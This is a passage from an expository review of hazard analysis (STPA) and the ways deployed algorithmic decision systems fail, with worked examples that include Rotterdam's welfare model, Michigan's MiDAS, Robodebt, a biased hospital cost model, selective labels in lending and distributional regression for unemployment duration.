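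Of the study's eight participants, four worked for the city, two for a municipal ombudsman's office and two for civil society organisations. Six added to a map of the system that the researchers had drawn largely from the city's public algorithm register. Civil society staff added ways of complaining that were missing from the register, and city staff added the politicians who approve the tool. An ombudsman employee suggested that a check might fail because a citizen's data were out of date.

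The researchers combined the maps and found hazards that the register alone would not have revealed. For example, the city sends complaints to the caseworker responsible for the case, and it had no error metrics for Avola. The city's fundamental rights assessment described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached". The city might therefore handle fifty complaints separately without noticing that the same faulty rule had caused them all, and nobody would ask the supplier to correct it.

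The public register recorded that the city had carried out the rights assessment but left out its contents. An ombudsman or a court would need more than that to judge a complaint. De Troya and colleagues obtained the document and found no evidence of rights violations in it. Their scenarios are hypothetical, and no caseworkers, benefit recipients or software developers took part in the study, although the scenarios depend heavily on what caseworkers do. Interviews might have ruled out some scenarios and added others.

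Rotterdam used a learned model to help choose which welfare recipients to re-examine. In 2019 the model led to 22% of the city's fraud investigations, and the city stopped using it in 2021. Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, later reconstructed the system from public documents, filling some gaps in their diagram with assumptions. They described five ways in which control could have failed:

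- The city could use poor or biased data.
- Staff could misinterpret the model's results, or be unable to challenge them.
- Recipients did not learn that a model had selected them.
- People who depended on the benefit might be reluctant to complain, and would find it hard to argue that a model had treated them unfairly.
- Someone whom investigators had cleared could be selected again, because the person's data had hardly changed.

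Buszydlik and colleagues then concluded that, even on optimistic assumptions, explanations of the model's results could reduce only two of these problems: staff misinterpreting results and people finding it hard to complain. The model used 315 features, which form 49,455 pairs, so staff could check only a few of the possible interactions. One method for telling people what would have changed their result produced suggestions that altered up to 70 features. For people whom investigators had already cleared, limiting repeated investigations would be simpler than any explanation.

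Rotterdam had also developed tools to measure whether the model affected some groups more than others, but the operators never actively used them. The city's court of audit found that nobody was clearly responsible for the whole system. These tools could protect people only if somebody had the job of using them and the authority to act on the results.

### What practitioners report

Public employees recognise many of the same problems. *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector* (Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with twelve Dutch professionals who develop, manage or supervise machine learning systems. They described five kinds of risk factor: complicated organisations, weak safety culture, lack of knowledge, poor data or algorithms, and complicated systems.

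In one account, which resembles the checkbox story, a citizen kept receiving wrong decisions until the organisations involved met and discovered that one had misunderstood the other's data. Another interviewee worried about overlapping responsibilities, because each person may assume that a colleague will catch the problem. Several emphasised that staff must feel able to criticise a system. Leveson similarly calls blame the enemy of safety, because people who expect punishment are less likely to report mistakes.

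Delfos and colleagues also noted that the interviewees did not discuss explicit safety goals and constraints, a structure of controls across the organisation, or the tendency of systems to become riskier over time. The researchers argue that these subjects deserve more attention. But they had asked broadly about risks and ways to reduce them, and the interviewees were not safety engineers, so some may have used such controls without describing them in those terms.

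Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies in 2022 about social and ethical risks. They spent about five minutes introducing each of two methods, FMEA and STPA, and ten minutes discussing it. Participants generally liked the structure of both methods. They valued STPA for starting with the people affected and for including the interactions between people and models, but they were more familiar with FMEA.

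The participants were less confident that their companies would use STPA. Product teams earn recognition for launching products, and a hazard analysis can delay a launch. One product manager said the methods were very far from the existing engineering culture. Another participant had struggled to get people to write down a model of an entire machine learning system, which is the second step of STPA. Participants wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before they invested in it. These were first impressions from people without training in safety engineering, so they are better evidence about obstacles to adoption than about the quality of the method.

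### Probabilities, time and the choice of losses

STPA lists scenarios without estimating how likely they are. Leveson defends this, arguing that probability estimates tend to leave out what people cannot easily measure, such as pressure on staff. Kroll and colleagues add that organisations often multiply small failure probabilities, some of them supplied by the manufacturer, and then ignore the risk because the result is tiny.

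Suppose 1,000 entitled families receive a recommendation to refuse their benefit. A caseworker, a quality check and the complaints office each miss 10% of the errors that reach them. If they miss errors independently, one family goes without its benefit. If all three consult the same outdated register, they may miss the same errors, and up to 100 families could go without. An analyst who draws the control structure can see that all three depend on the register.

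Despite that defence, an agency needs numbers if it has forty scenarios and money to address only ten. It could use STPA to find the scenarios and then check a sample of past cases to see how often the dangerous circumstances occur. For the father with the old salary, it would count how many claimants in the sample had recently lost a job. The sample would miss circumstances that have never occurred, so the agency should not discard a severe scenario just because the count is zero.

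The method also takes time and expertise. To analyze a system that injects insulin automatically, *From Silos to Systems* relied on monthly meetings between its lead author and two specialists over eight months. Its three case studies required nine control diagrams. The paper provides templates and a worked example to reduce the effort, and its guide was tested with graduate students. A small municipality could start with the decisions that can do the most damage, such as stopping a payment.

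The results depend on who chooses the losses. Managers might list fraud and wasted money but omit the humiliation of a repeated investigation. *From Silos to Systems* recommends that several analysts with different backgrounds do the work and compare their lists. It also points out that listing losses at the start makes an omission easier to notice and challenge. That helps only if someone who would object sees the list. Inviting an ombudsman or a welfare organisation is a start, though ombudsman staff in the Avola study said that system maps were far from their own way of thinking, which starts with the person affected.

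Rismani and colleagues also note that neither STPA nor FMEA can settle whether a technology is good for society. In their example, a hazard analysis might make a system that classifies people by gender slightly safer without answering the objection to building it. Dobbe is more hopeful and suggests that the analysis could help an organisation decide whether to use AI at all. It can do so when nobody can find a way to enforce an essential constraint. For example, if an agency cannot keep paying households while it checks their claims, it has a reason not to let a model trigger suspensions.

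### Does the analysis prevent harm?

The best evidence comes from safety engineering in general, which Rismani and colleagues credit with large reductions in accidents in fields such as aerospace and medical devices. They also note that new regulations and organisational changes accompanied its adoption in industries such as medical devices and cars. This makes it hard to know how much of the improvement came from hazard analysis, and these industries used many methods besides STPA.

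The studies discussed here show that STPA can produce plausible and specific explanations when applied to decision systems. The childcare benefits analysis came after the harm, and the Rotterdam analysis came after the city had abandoned its model. The Avola study examined a working tool but did not check whether the city later adopted any constraints or made fewer wrong decisions. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon analysed the sepsis model while it was still in development, which is the most useful time to find a hazard, but they too reported hazards, not later outcomes.

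Researchers could test the method more directly by giving analysts who do not know the childcare benefits case only the documents that existed before the scandal. Researchers would then record whether the analysts find the monitoring list and the checkbox, and how many false alarms they raise. A stronger test would randomly assign new municipal tools to either STPA or the city's usual review before launch, then compare wrongful refusals a year later. The cities would have to check a random sample of decisions in both groups, because counting complaints would miss people who never complain.

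## How deployed decision systems cause harm

Analysts looking for hazards can learn from five kinds of failure that recur in deployed decision systems. A fairness audit would have caught some of them, but often only if the auditor had compared the right outcomes.

### Predicting cost instead of need

American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex health problems extra nursing and appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use models to choose whom to enrol. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used model with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

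The model predicted how much each patient's care would cost, without using race, and the hospital treated a high predicted cost as a sign of great medical need. But Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, perhaps because Black patients had more trouble getting care or less trust in doctors. They therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

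Laboratory results and blood pressure readings agreed with the diagnosis counts. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. The agreement matters because a count of diagnoses also depends on access to care, and a patient who never sees a doctor has no diagnoses.

Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally sick. Black patients' share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase does not measure how much illness the extra care would have prevented.

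A fairness audit could easily have cleared this model. The model would have passed a test of calibration on costs, because patients with the same score had similar costs whatever their race. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. A test of demographic parity would have been even more misleading, because an auditor might have concluded that the model favoured Black patients. Black patients made up 11.9% of the records but 17.7% of those above the cutoff, so the model selected roughly 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of White patients.

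Only comparing the scores with health itself reveals the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* similarly argues that a conventional validity check would have accepted cost as a reliable measure and approved the model.

The choice of label made a large difference. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's data, again excluding race. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The model trained on chronic conditions was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model trained on cost.

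Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

### Issuing the same mistake thousands of times

A caseworker who misjudges a claim harms one household. A computer that applies an invalid rule repeats the mistake for everyone the rule covers.

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide fraud cases. The agency was short of money after the 2008 financial crisis, and the state's auditor had found that it might be overlooking millions of dollars in overpayments (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

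MiDAS did not use machine learning to decide who had committed fraud. It applied "logic trees", which were fixed rules supplied by the agency. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, described how a case could go from suspicion to seized wages without human involvement:

1. The software found a discrepancy between a claim and an employer's records, and sent the claimant a questionnaire.
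2. If the claimant did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, the software recorded intentional fraud. It did the same if the claimant chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if the claimant also denied giving false information on purpose.
3. The software sent notices that did not explain why the agency believed the claimant had acted intentionally.
4. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, the software demanded repayment, a penalty and interest. If the claimant still did not pay, the agency took tax refunds and then part of the claimant's wages.

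The software could not determine intent. The agency had also redesigned the questionnaire, removing the warning that failing to reply would lead to a finding of fraud.

Patti Jo Cahoo stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, and she did not answer it. A year later, the agency demanded $34,475, consisting of $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of four times that amount. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming. That may explain why she did not reply, but it is not evidence of fraud.

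Some of the discrepancies were also false. An earlier opinion, *Cahoo v. SAS Inst.*, describes how MiDAS averaged a person's income over all the weeks in a quarter. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, loses her job and claims benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. The software divides her $6,000 by 13 and treats her as having earned about $462 every week, including the seven when she had no work.

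Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same mistake on a larger scale between 2015 and 2019. It spread a person's annual income evenly over every fortnight and demanded repayment of any benefits that then seemed too high. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady incomes, which many people who claim unemployment benefits don't have. The calculation was simple arithmetic, with no machine learning. In 2021, the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million of it.

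Estimates of the number of errors in Michigan vary. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* reports more than 60,000 fraud determinations, an error rate of 93%, and 40,000 people wrongly accused. Bridge Magazine traces the 93% to a state review of just over 20,000 claims, and InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that it applied to findings that no human had reviewed, so the rate should not be applied to all 60,000 determinations. Human review may not have helped much, because staff could decide cases using the same logic trees.

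Carr describes people who lost their homes, went bankrupt or still fail credit checks. The agency turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. In January 2024, a state court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, an average of less than $7,000 each.

If 93% of findings were wrong in every group, a metric comparing error rates between groups would show no difference. The agency's accounts would not have revealed the problem either. According to Kohl, the agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year, which managers could have mistaken for success. An official could have found the problem much more simply by checking ten random automatic findings for evidence of fraud, because about nine would probably have been wrong.

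### Losing accuracy in a new place or period

A model can be accurate where its developers tested it and much less accurate elsewhere. The National Academies explain that training tends to keep average error low by accepting more mistakes on rare cases to get fewer on common ones. When the rare cases become common, the average error rises. Their example is a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then used in a hospital that treats many veterans or people from rural areas.

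Suppose two hospitals use the same model, and at both it makes errors on 4% of ordinary patients and 30% of patients with several serious illnesses. At the first hospital, 5% of patients have several serious illnesses, so the overall error rate is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 30% = 5.3%. At the second, 40% do, so the overall rate is 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 30% = 14.4%. The second hospital's rate is higher only because more of its patients have several serious illnesses.

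Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, offered American hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had developed the model with records from three health systems and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, and in 2021 they reported an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

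Epic and the researchers also defined the onset of sepsis differently, so the change of hospital does not explain the whole difference. This is a reason to check how a supplier defined the outcome before relying on its figures.

In 2022, Epic released a revised model with a different definition of sepsis and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. The 2021 results therefore do not show how well a hospital's current version works. Results from another hospital may not either, since local training can produce a different model at each hospital.

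A fairness audit would catch a loss of accuracy only if the loss affected some groups more than others. A hospital therefore needs to test a model on its own recent patients before acting on any alerts, and to repeat the test when its patients or procedures change.

### Learning outcomes only for the people selected

A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. Suppose 100 people in two groups of 50 apply:

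| Group | Decision | Applicants | Repaid, or would have repaid | Does the lender learn this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accepted | 40 | 36 | yes |
| 1 | Rejected | 10 | 2 | no |
| 2 | Accepted | 20 | 18 | yes |
| 2 | Rejected | 30 | 18 | no |

The lender sees that 90% of the people it accepted in each group repaid. It accepted 36 of the 38 people in group 1 who would repay (95%), but only 18 of the 36 in group 2 (50%), turning away the other 18. Equal opportunity therefore fails by 45 percentage points. The lender cannot calculate this gap because it does not see whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

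The lender can see that it accepted 80% of group 1 and 40% of group 2, so an audit of demographic parity would detect the gap. But the audit could not determine whether any of the 30 rejected applicants in group 2 would have repaid, because the lender's records would look the same if all of them would have defaulted.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that equal results among accepted people do not guarantee equal results overall. Comparing only accepted people is useless for checking equal opportunity, because every group's acceptance rate is then 100% (36 out of 36 and 18 out of 18 in the table).

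The lender could use a model to predict the missing outcomes, but this can introduce another error. Let r be the share of a group that the lender rejects. Let ε be the predicted repayment rate among those rejected people minus their true rate. For the difference between the groups' overall repayment rates, Valdrighi and colleagues show that:

observed gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₂ε₂)

In the table, 76% of group 1 and 72% of group 2 would repay, a true gap of 4 points. Suppose the model is right about group 1 but predicts that only 6 of the 30 rejected people in group 2 would repay. With r₂ = 0.6 and ε₂ = 6/30 − 18/30 = −0.4, the observed gap is 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.28. The lender would wrongly conclude that group 2 is much less creditworthy and would put the gap in equal opportunity at 20 points instead of 45.

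Valdrighi and colleagues propose a lending method that continues to accept some applicants whose outcomes are uncertain, to learn how they turn out. It also limits how much rejected applicants differ from those accepted in the past, because a lender has little basis for predicting the outcomes of people unlike those it has accepted.

In a simulation based on credit scores, four methods given outcomes only for accepted applicants produced gaps in equal opportunity of 0.30 to 0.41, while the new method produced a gap of 0.03. But the new method made less money. Starting with 1,000 units, it gained about 246, while the other four gained about 625 to 630. In a simulation of school admissions, which used a different fairness metric, the new method's gap was 0.12, still well above the target of 0.05.

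The guarantees also require that every kind of person the lender might reject had some chance of acceptance in the past. If the lender has never accepted anyone like the self-employed baker, it has no outcomes it can use to estimate its error about her. Accepting people at random would provide some of these outcomes, but applicants who default may be worse off than if the lender had refused them. A safer option is to ask rejected applicants for permission to check later whether they repaid a loan from another lender, although those loans may have had different terms.

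Derek Mobley, the plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday*, says that employers using Workday's screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In May 2025, a federal judge in California allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age discrimination claim, without deciding whether the tools discriminated. An employer using such tools can compare rejection rates by age, but it does not learn how well the people it rejected would have done the job.

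### Training the next model on earlier decisions

Missing outcomes can do more damage when an agency uses its records to train another model. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 households that receive a benefit, and 10% of the households in each are overpaid. The agency inspects 50 households in each district. On average, it would find five overpayments in each, but by chance it finds six in district A and four in district B.

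The agency trains a model that treats every household without a recorded overpayment as correctly paid, including those it never inspected. The model therefore estimates a rate of 0.6% in district A and 0.4% in district B. The agency sends 80 of its next 100 inspections to district A because its estimated rate is higher. If inspectors again find every overpayment they come across, the expected results are:

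| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections in round 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Overpayments found in round 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Inspections in round 2 | 80 | 20 |
| Overpayments found in round 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Total overpayments on record | 14 | 6 |

District A had 1.5 times as many recorded overpayments as district B after the first round, and has 2.3 times as many after the second. The true rates never differed. In each round, the share of households with a newly recorded overpayment is:

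recorded rate = share of households inspected × share of inspected households found to be overpaid

In round 2 this gives 8% × 10% = 0.8% in district A and 2% × 10% = 0.2% in district B. The two results differ only because of where the inspectors went, and the model has learned that difference. In that round, the inspectors also investigated 72 correctly paid households in district A and 18 in district B.

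An audit that compared how often inspections find overpayments would detect no problem, because the rate in round 2 is 10% in both districts. Comparing how many households the agency inspects in each district would reveal the difference. The agency could also correct the model by dividing each district's overpayments by its number of inspections. Over both rounds, that gives 14/130 = 10.8% and 6/70 = 8.6%, which is closer to the truth than the 12% and 8% from round 1 alone. This correction works only while the agency keeps inspecting some households in both districts, preferably chosen at random.

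The Dutch tax administration created a similar loop before the childcare benefits scandal, when it trained risk models on its own list of suspects.

Decisions can also change the characteristics that later decisions depend on. In the lending simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, a borrower's credit score rises by one point after repayment and falls by one after a default, while a rejected applicant's score stays the same. Suppose a lender accepts only scores of 5 or more, and two applicants who would both repay start with scores of 5 and 4. After two rounds, the first has a score of 7 and the second still has 4. So a lender that satisfies a fairness metric in each round may still widen the gap in scores between groups over time.

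### Between the model and the people who use it

Some of these failures begin after developers have finished a model. In interviews in 2021 and 2022, staff at two Dutch banks described several weak points between their models and the people who used them.

One bank used models to sort alerts about possible money laundering, aiming to save analysts time by reducing false alerts. The staff did not mention that each false alert also meant investigating an innocent customer. The bank chose a goal that was convenient to measure and left out some of the harm, much as the hospital had when it used costs.

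The developers did not involve the analysts until a model was ready for testing. The analysts could not understand the technical descriptions of its features, so they had to write their own guide. Developers tested another model outside the software analysts used to handle cases, and some of its first real alerts contained no transactions. New versions of a model had to pass several checks, but the IT department could change the underlying data without those checks. Such changes could make an unchanged model less accurate.

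Because of how the bank interpreted privacy law, its staff also could not test the models for bias by ethnicity or origin.

The other bank used a model to choose which customers should receive emails about investing. Its results became unusable when share prices fell in March 2020, because the training data included nothing similar. An analyst checked the list before the bank sent any emails, but it contained only customer numbers, not the reasons for choosing them. A badly targeted email does little harm, but the same arrangement would be dangerous if the list were used to decide whose benefits to stop.

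### Which check finds which failure

An agency can match its checks to the failures it is most likely to have:

| Failure | Who is harmed | Check that detects it |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicts the wrong outcome | People whose needs the recorded outcome understates, such as sick patients with low costs | Compare scores with a direct measure of need in each group |
| An invalid rule produces errors in bulk | Anyone the rule covers, in any group | Look for evidence in a random sample of findings before sending any notices |
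| The model loses accuracy in a new place or period | Everyone who depends on it, especially people who were rare in the training data | Test the model on recent local cases before use, and again after any change |
| The agency learns outcomes only for people it selects | Rejected people who would have succeeded | Accept a small random sample, or follow up people who were rejected |
| Decisions shape the next model's training data | Correctly paid households in areas with too many inspections | Compare inspection rates, and keep some inspections random |

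## Predicting a distribution for each person instead of a single score

Checks like these measure how a model performs over many cases, but a caseworker also needs to know how uncertain the prediction is for one person. Kaiser and colleagues' model provides this information by estimating a distribution of possible outcomes for each job seeker instead of a single score. The office can use the distribution to calculate the expected duration of unemployment, a likely range for it, or the chance that it will exceed any given limit.

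### Two job seekers with the same expected duration

Ordinary regression estimates only the expected outcome for a person. Distributional regression assumes a family of distributions and estimates every parameter from the person's features. The gamma distribution suits durations of unemployment because it excludes negative values and has a long tail of high ones. Its two parameters can be the mean μ and the variance σ².

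Suppose a model predicts that an accountant and a stage designer will both be unemployed for 9 months on average, with a variance of 9 for the accountant and 81 for the designer. A gamma distribution has shape μ²/σ² and scale σ²/μ, which are 9 and 1 for the accountant and 1 and 9 for the designer. If T is the duration in months, their chances of reaching 12 months are:

Accountant: Pr(T ≥ 12) = e^(−12) × (1 + 12 + 12²/2! + … + 12⁸/8!) ≈ 0.16

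Designer: Pr(T ≥ 12) = e^(−12/9) ≈ 0.26

The two differ even more at other durations:

| | Accountant | Stage designer |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 0.4% | 28% |
| 12 months or more | 16% | 26% |
| 24 months or more | 0.02% | 7% |

An office that ranks people by expected duration would treat the two alike, but one that wants to prevent long-term unemployment would help the designer first. A higher variance can also mean a lower risk. If both had an expected duration of 15 months, with a variance of 15 for the accountant and 225 for the designer, the accountant would have a 77% chance of reaching 12 months and the designer 45%.

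The model learns the variance from how much durations differ among people with similar features. Training selects the parameters that make the recorded durations most likely, by minimising the negative log-likelihood:

−Σ log p(tᵢ | μᵢ, σᵢ²), summed over past spells i

Here tᵢ is the recorded duration and p is the gamma density. A spell of 9 months has a density of 0.13 under the accountant's distribution and 0.04 under the designer's. For a spell of 20 months, the densities are 0.001 and 0.012. If people like the designer often have spells of 20 months, the wider distribution fits them better.

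The probabilities can be wrong if the assumed family of distributions is wrong, even when the mean and variance are right. Suppose half of a group of seasonal workers return to their old employer almost at once and the other half wait 18 months. Their waiting times have a mean of 9 months and a variance of 81, the same as the designer's, but their chance of reaching 12 months is 50%, not 26%. Conformal prediction, which a later section explains, avoids assumptions of this kind.

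### An interpretable term and a flexible term

Kaiser and colleagues wanted a model that could be flexible and still show how sensitive features such as citizenship affect each prediction. They used a method from Rügamer, Kolb and Klein (2020), in *Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression*, and wrote it as:

θ_k(X, A) = h_k( f_A(A) + f_X(X) )

θ_k is one parameter of the distribution, such as the mean or the variance. A contains the sensitive features and X all the others. The term f_A is a simple sum of effects that people can read, while f_X can be a neural network. The function h_k keeps the parameter within its permitted range. For example, an exponential function keeps a variance positive.

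Simply adding a neural network to a readable term can make the readable term meaningless. Suppose age enters both terms, and its true effect is 0.5. The readable term might contain the full 0.5, or it might contain 0.1 while the network contributes 0.4. Both versions make the same predictions, so the data cannot show which is right. Rügamer and colleagues solve this by removing from the output of the network's second-to-last layer everything that a linear combination of the readable features could reproduce:

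Ũ = (I − P) Û

Û is the output of that layer, I is the identity matrix, and P projects onto the readable features. In simulations, this method recovered the separate effects well unless random noise overwhelmed them.

The correction applies only to features that enter both terms. If citizenship enters only f_A, a network could still infer something about it from a person's employment history, so setting the citizenship effect to zero would not remove all differences between Germans and non-Germans. Kaiser and colleagues note that developers would have to eliminate this indirect influence too.

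### The study of German job seekers

Kaiser and colleagues trained two models on 86,692 spells of unemployment from 2015 and tested them on 89,710 from 2016, of which 12.8% became long-term. One model used a gamma distribution for the length of a spell. The other, which is the same as logistic regression, used a Bernoulli distribution for whether the spell would last longer than 12 months. Both used gender, citizenship, age and 153 other features.

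Neither model contained a neural network. Both used a smooth curve for age and linear effects for all other variables, because earlier work on these records had found that complex models performed about as well as simple ones. The study therefore tests distributional regression, but not its combination with deep learning.

For the gamma model, the estimates for the four groups were as follows, with all other features set to zero:

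| Group | Mean | Variance | Variance factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| German men | 0.87 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| German women | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.01 |
| Non-German men | 1.42 | 2.74 | 1.36 |
| Non-German women | 1.50 | 2.99 | 1.33 |

Hardly anyone has a zero for every other feature, so these durations don't describe real people, but their ratios are informative. The model predicts a mean unemployment duration 1.42/0.87 = 1.6 times as long for a non-German man as for a German man with the same other features, and a variance 3.6 times as large. Much of the extra variance comes with the longer duration, since a variance that grew only with the square of the mean would be 2.7 times as large.

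The variance factor measures the variance relative to the squared mean. The paper prints its formula as μ²/σ², but the column's values match the inverse, σ²/μ². For non-German men, 2.74/1.42² = 1.36, whereas the printed formula would give 0.74. A reader who trusted the printed formula would conclude that durations were more predictable for non-Germans, when they were less predictable according to the model.

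The expected duration is 28% longer for German women than for German men. Kaiser and colleagues saw no strong differences between men and women, but that description fits the variance factor better than the mean. The table has no standard errors, so the smaller differences are hard to judge.

The features that best predicted the mean mostly differed from those that best predicted the variance. Only the time a person had previously spent on means-tested unemployment benefit was among the top five for both. Going from the lowest to the highest value of this feature multiplied the expected duration by 14.4 and the variance by 1.6.

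Kaiser and colleagues then let the models refer uncertain cases to a caseworker. When the models decided every case, they were least accurate for non-German women. As they referred more cases, their remaining decisions became more accurate and the groups' accuracy moved closer together. Kern, Bach and colleagues (2024) also found in *When Small Decisions Have Big Impact* that such models can be considerably less accurate for vulnerable groups than on average.

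However, both models were poor at detecting the people who became long-term unemployed, and accuracy can hide this. If 128 of 1,000 job seekers become long-term unemployed, a rule that predicts a short spell for everyone is right 87% of the time. Suppose the office refers the 250 people with the highest scores, and they include 74 of the 128, roughly what the best model for these records achieved. The rule is then right for 696 of the remaining 750, or 93%, but it detects none of the 54 who become long-term unemployed. Those 54 get no support, and no caseworker looks at their cases.

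### Does a fair model have to represent unequal variance?

Kaiser and colleagues argue that a model cannot be fair if it ignores unequal variance, because the same prediction then means different things for different people. This happens with the accountant and the designer if the office sees only "9 months" for each of them.

If the office uses the chance of reaching 12 months, it doesn't need to estimate each person's variance separately. A well-calibrated logistic regression could give the accountant 0.16 and the designer 0.26, and these probabilities also determine the variances, because a Bernoulli distribution with probability p has variance p(1 − p). Kaiser and colleagues' second model is of this kind.

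Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues proved that an office with limited places reaches the most long-term unemployed people by ranking job seekers by their probability of becoming long-term unemployed. In a simple model where prediction errors are normally distributed with the same spread for everyone, ranking by expected duration of unemployment works equally well. The German estimates suggest that the spread differs between people, so an office that ranks by duration should model the variance or rank by probability instead.

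Modelling the variance does not make a system fair either. The gamma model predicts longer unemployment for non-Germans, so an office that supported everyone whose predicted unemployment exceeded a cutoff might violate demographic parity by a wide margin. The office would also still have to decide whether to help uncertain cases first, refer them or treat them like everyone else.

A variance estimate is more useful for finding people whose records contain too little information. Durations may look less predictable for non-Germans partly because German records cover little of what people did before they arrived. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* points out that employment services already have large datasets, so better predictions usually require richer information about each job seeker rather than more cases. An office could start by asking about foreign qualifications and jobs.

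### Does the study show that the system is safer?

Kaiser and colleagues cite Varshney and Alemzadeh's definition of safety, which requires reducing both the risk of harm and epistemic uncertainty about it. But the experiment represents only aleatoric uncertainty. The gamma variance describes how much outcomes vary among people with the same features, and the calculation treats the model's estimates as exactly right.

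The woman who ran her own bakery for 25 years would get a mean and variance calculated from effects that the gamma model had learned almost entirely from employees. Her variance might even be low, and the result wouldn't show that the training data included hardly anyone like her.

Kaiser and colleagues discuss epistemic uncertainty but focus on aleatoric uncertainty, because earlier work had covered differences in how well the data represent each group. Their experiment measured accuracy instead of harm, so giving someone an unnecessary place on a programme counted the same as missing someone who needed one. No caseworkers took part, so the experiment could not test whether they would have decided the referred cases any better. The study shows how an office could estimate risk in more detail and choose which cases to refer, but not that either step would prevent severe harm.

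### Estimating epistemic uncertainty

A developer can estimate epistemic uncertainty by training an ensemble, a set of models that differ in their training data or random starting values. For example, the developer can draw many random samples from the same records, with replacement, and fit a model to each. The models should make similar predictions for a person if the records contain many people like them, but the predictions can differ widely if the records contain few.

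With distributional regression, the developer can separate the two kinds of uncertainty about a duration. If model m predicts a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ², then:

total variance = average of the σₘ² + variance of the μₘ

Suppose one model predicts 6 months for the baker and another predicts 14, each with a variance of 20. The aleatoric part is 20. The two means each differ from their average of 10 by 4, so the epistemic part is 4² = 16, and the total variance is 36. The gamma model of Kaiser and colleagues is a single model, so it could estimate only the aleatoric part.

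Bayesian models estimate epistemic uncertainty in another way. They begin with a prior distribution, which describes what is plausible before seeing the data, and update it to a posterior distribution. Suppose an office has records of 6 former business owners, 3 of whom stayed unemployed, and of 100 warehouse workers, 50 of whom did. If the office considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally plausible beforehand, the posterior for each group is:

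Beta(number who stayed unemployed + 1, number who did not + 1)

This gives Beta(4, 4) for the business owners and Beta(51, 51) for the warehouse workers. Both have a mean of 0.5, but the 95% interval runs from 0.18 to 0.82 for the business owners and from 0.40 to 0.60 for the warehouse workers.

For a regression model, the prior covers the coefficients or a network's weights instead of a single rate. Rügamer and colleagues describe a Bayesian version of their method. Nobody can calculate its posterior exactly, so developers would have to approximate it by drawing many samples of plausible weights or by using variational inference, which is faster. Kaiser and colleagues did not use this version.

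Neither approach can make up for information that the records leave out. No model in an ensemble would have a record of the baker's 25 years of self-employment, so all of them might agree on a wrong prediction. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a prediction is right when they all learned from the same files.

### When equally accurate models disagree about a person

If two models are equally accurate overall but only one would give a job seeker a place on a programme, the office cannot use accuracy to justify its decision. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that a person refused a loan that an equally accurate model would have approved may have grounds to question whether the decision was fair and objective.

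Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measure such disagreement with self-consistency, the probability that two models from the same training process give a person the same yes-or-no prediction. If B₁ of B models predict yes and B₀ predict no, the estimate is:

SC = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests, models that combine many decision trees, on samples from COMPAS, a dataset of American defendants scored for their risk of reoffending. Self-consistency is the probability that two of these models, chosen at random, make the same prediction about a person. It is 1 if all 101 models agree, 0.80 if they split 90 to 11, and about 0.5 if they split 51 to 50, in which case using one model at random is like tossing a coin. About half of the test cases had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5.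 The average differences in error rates between racial groups were fairly small, so a fairness audit could have missed this disagreement between models.

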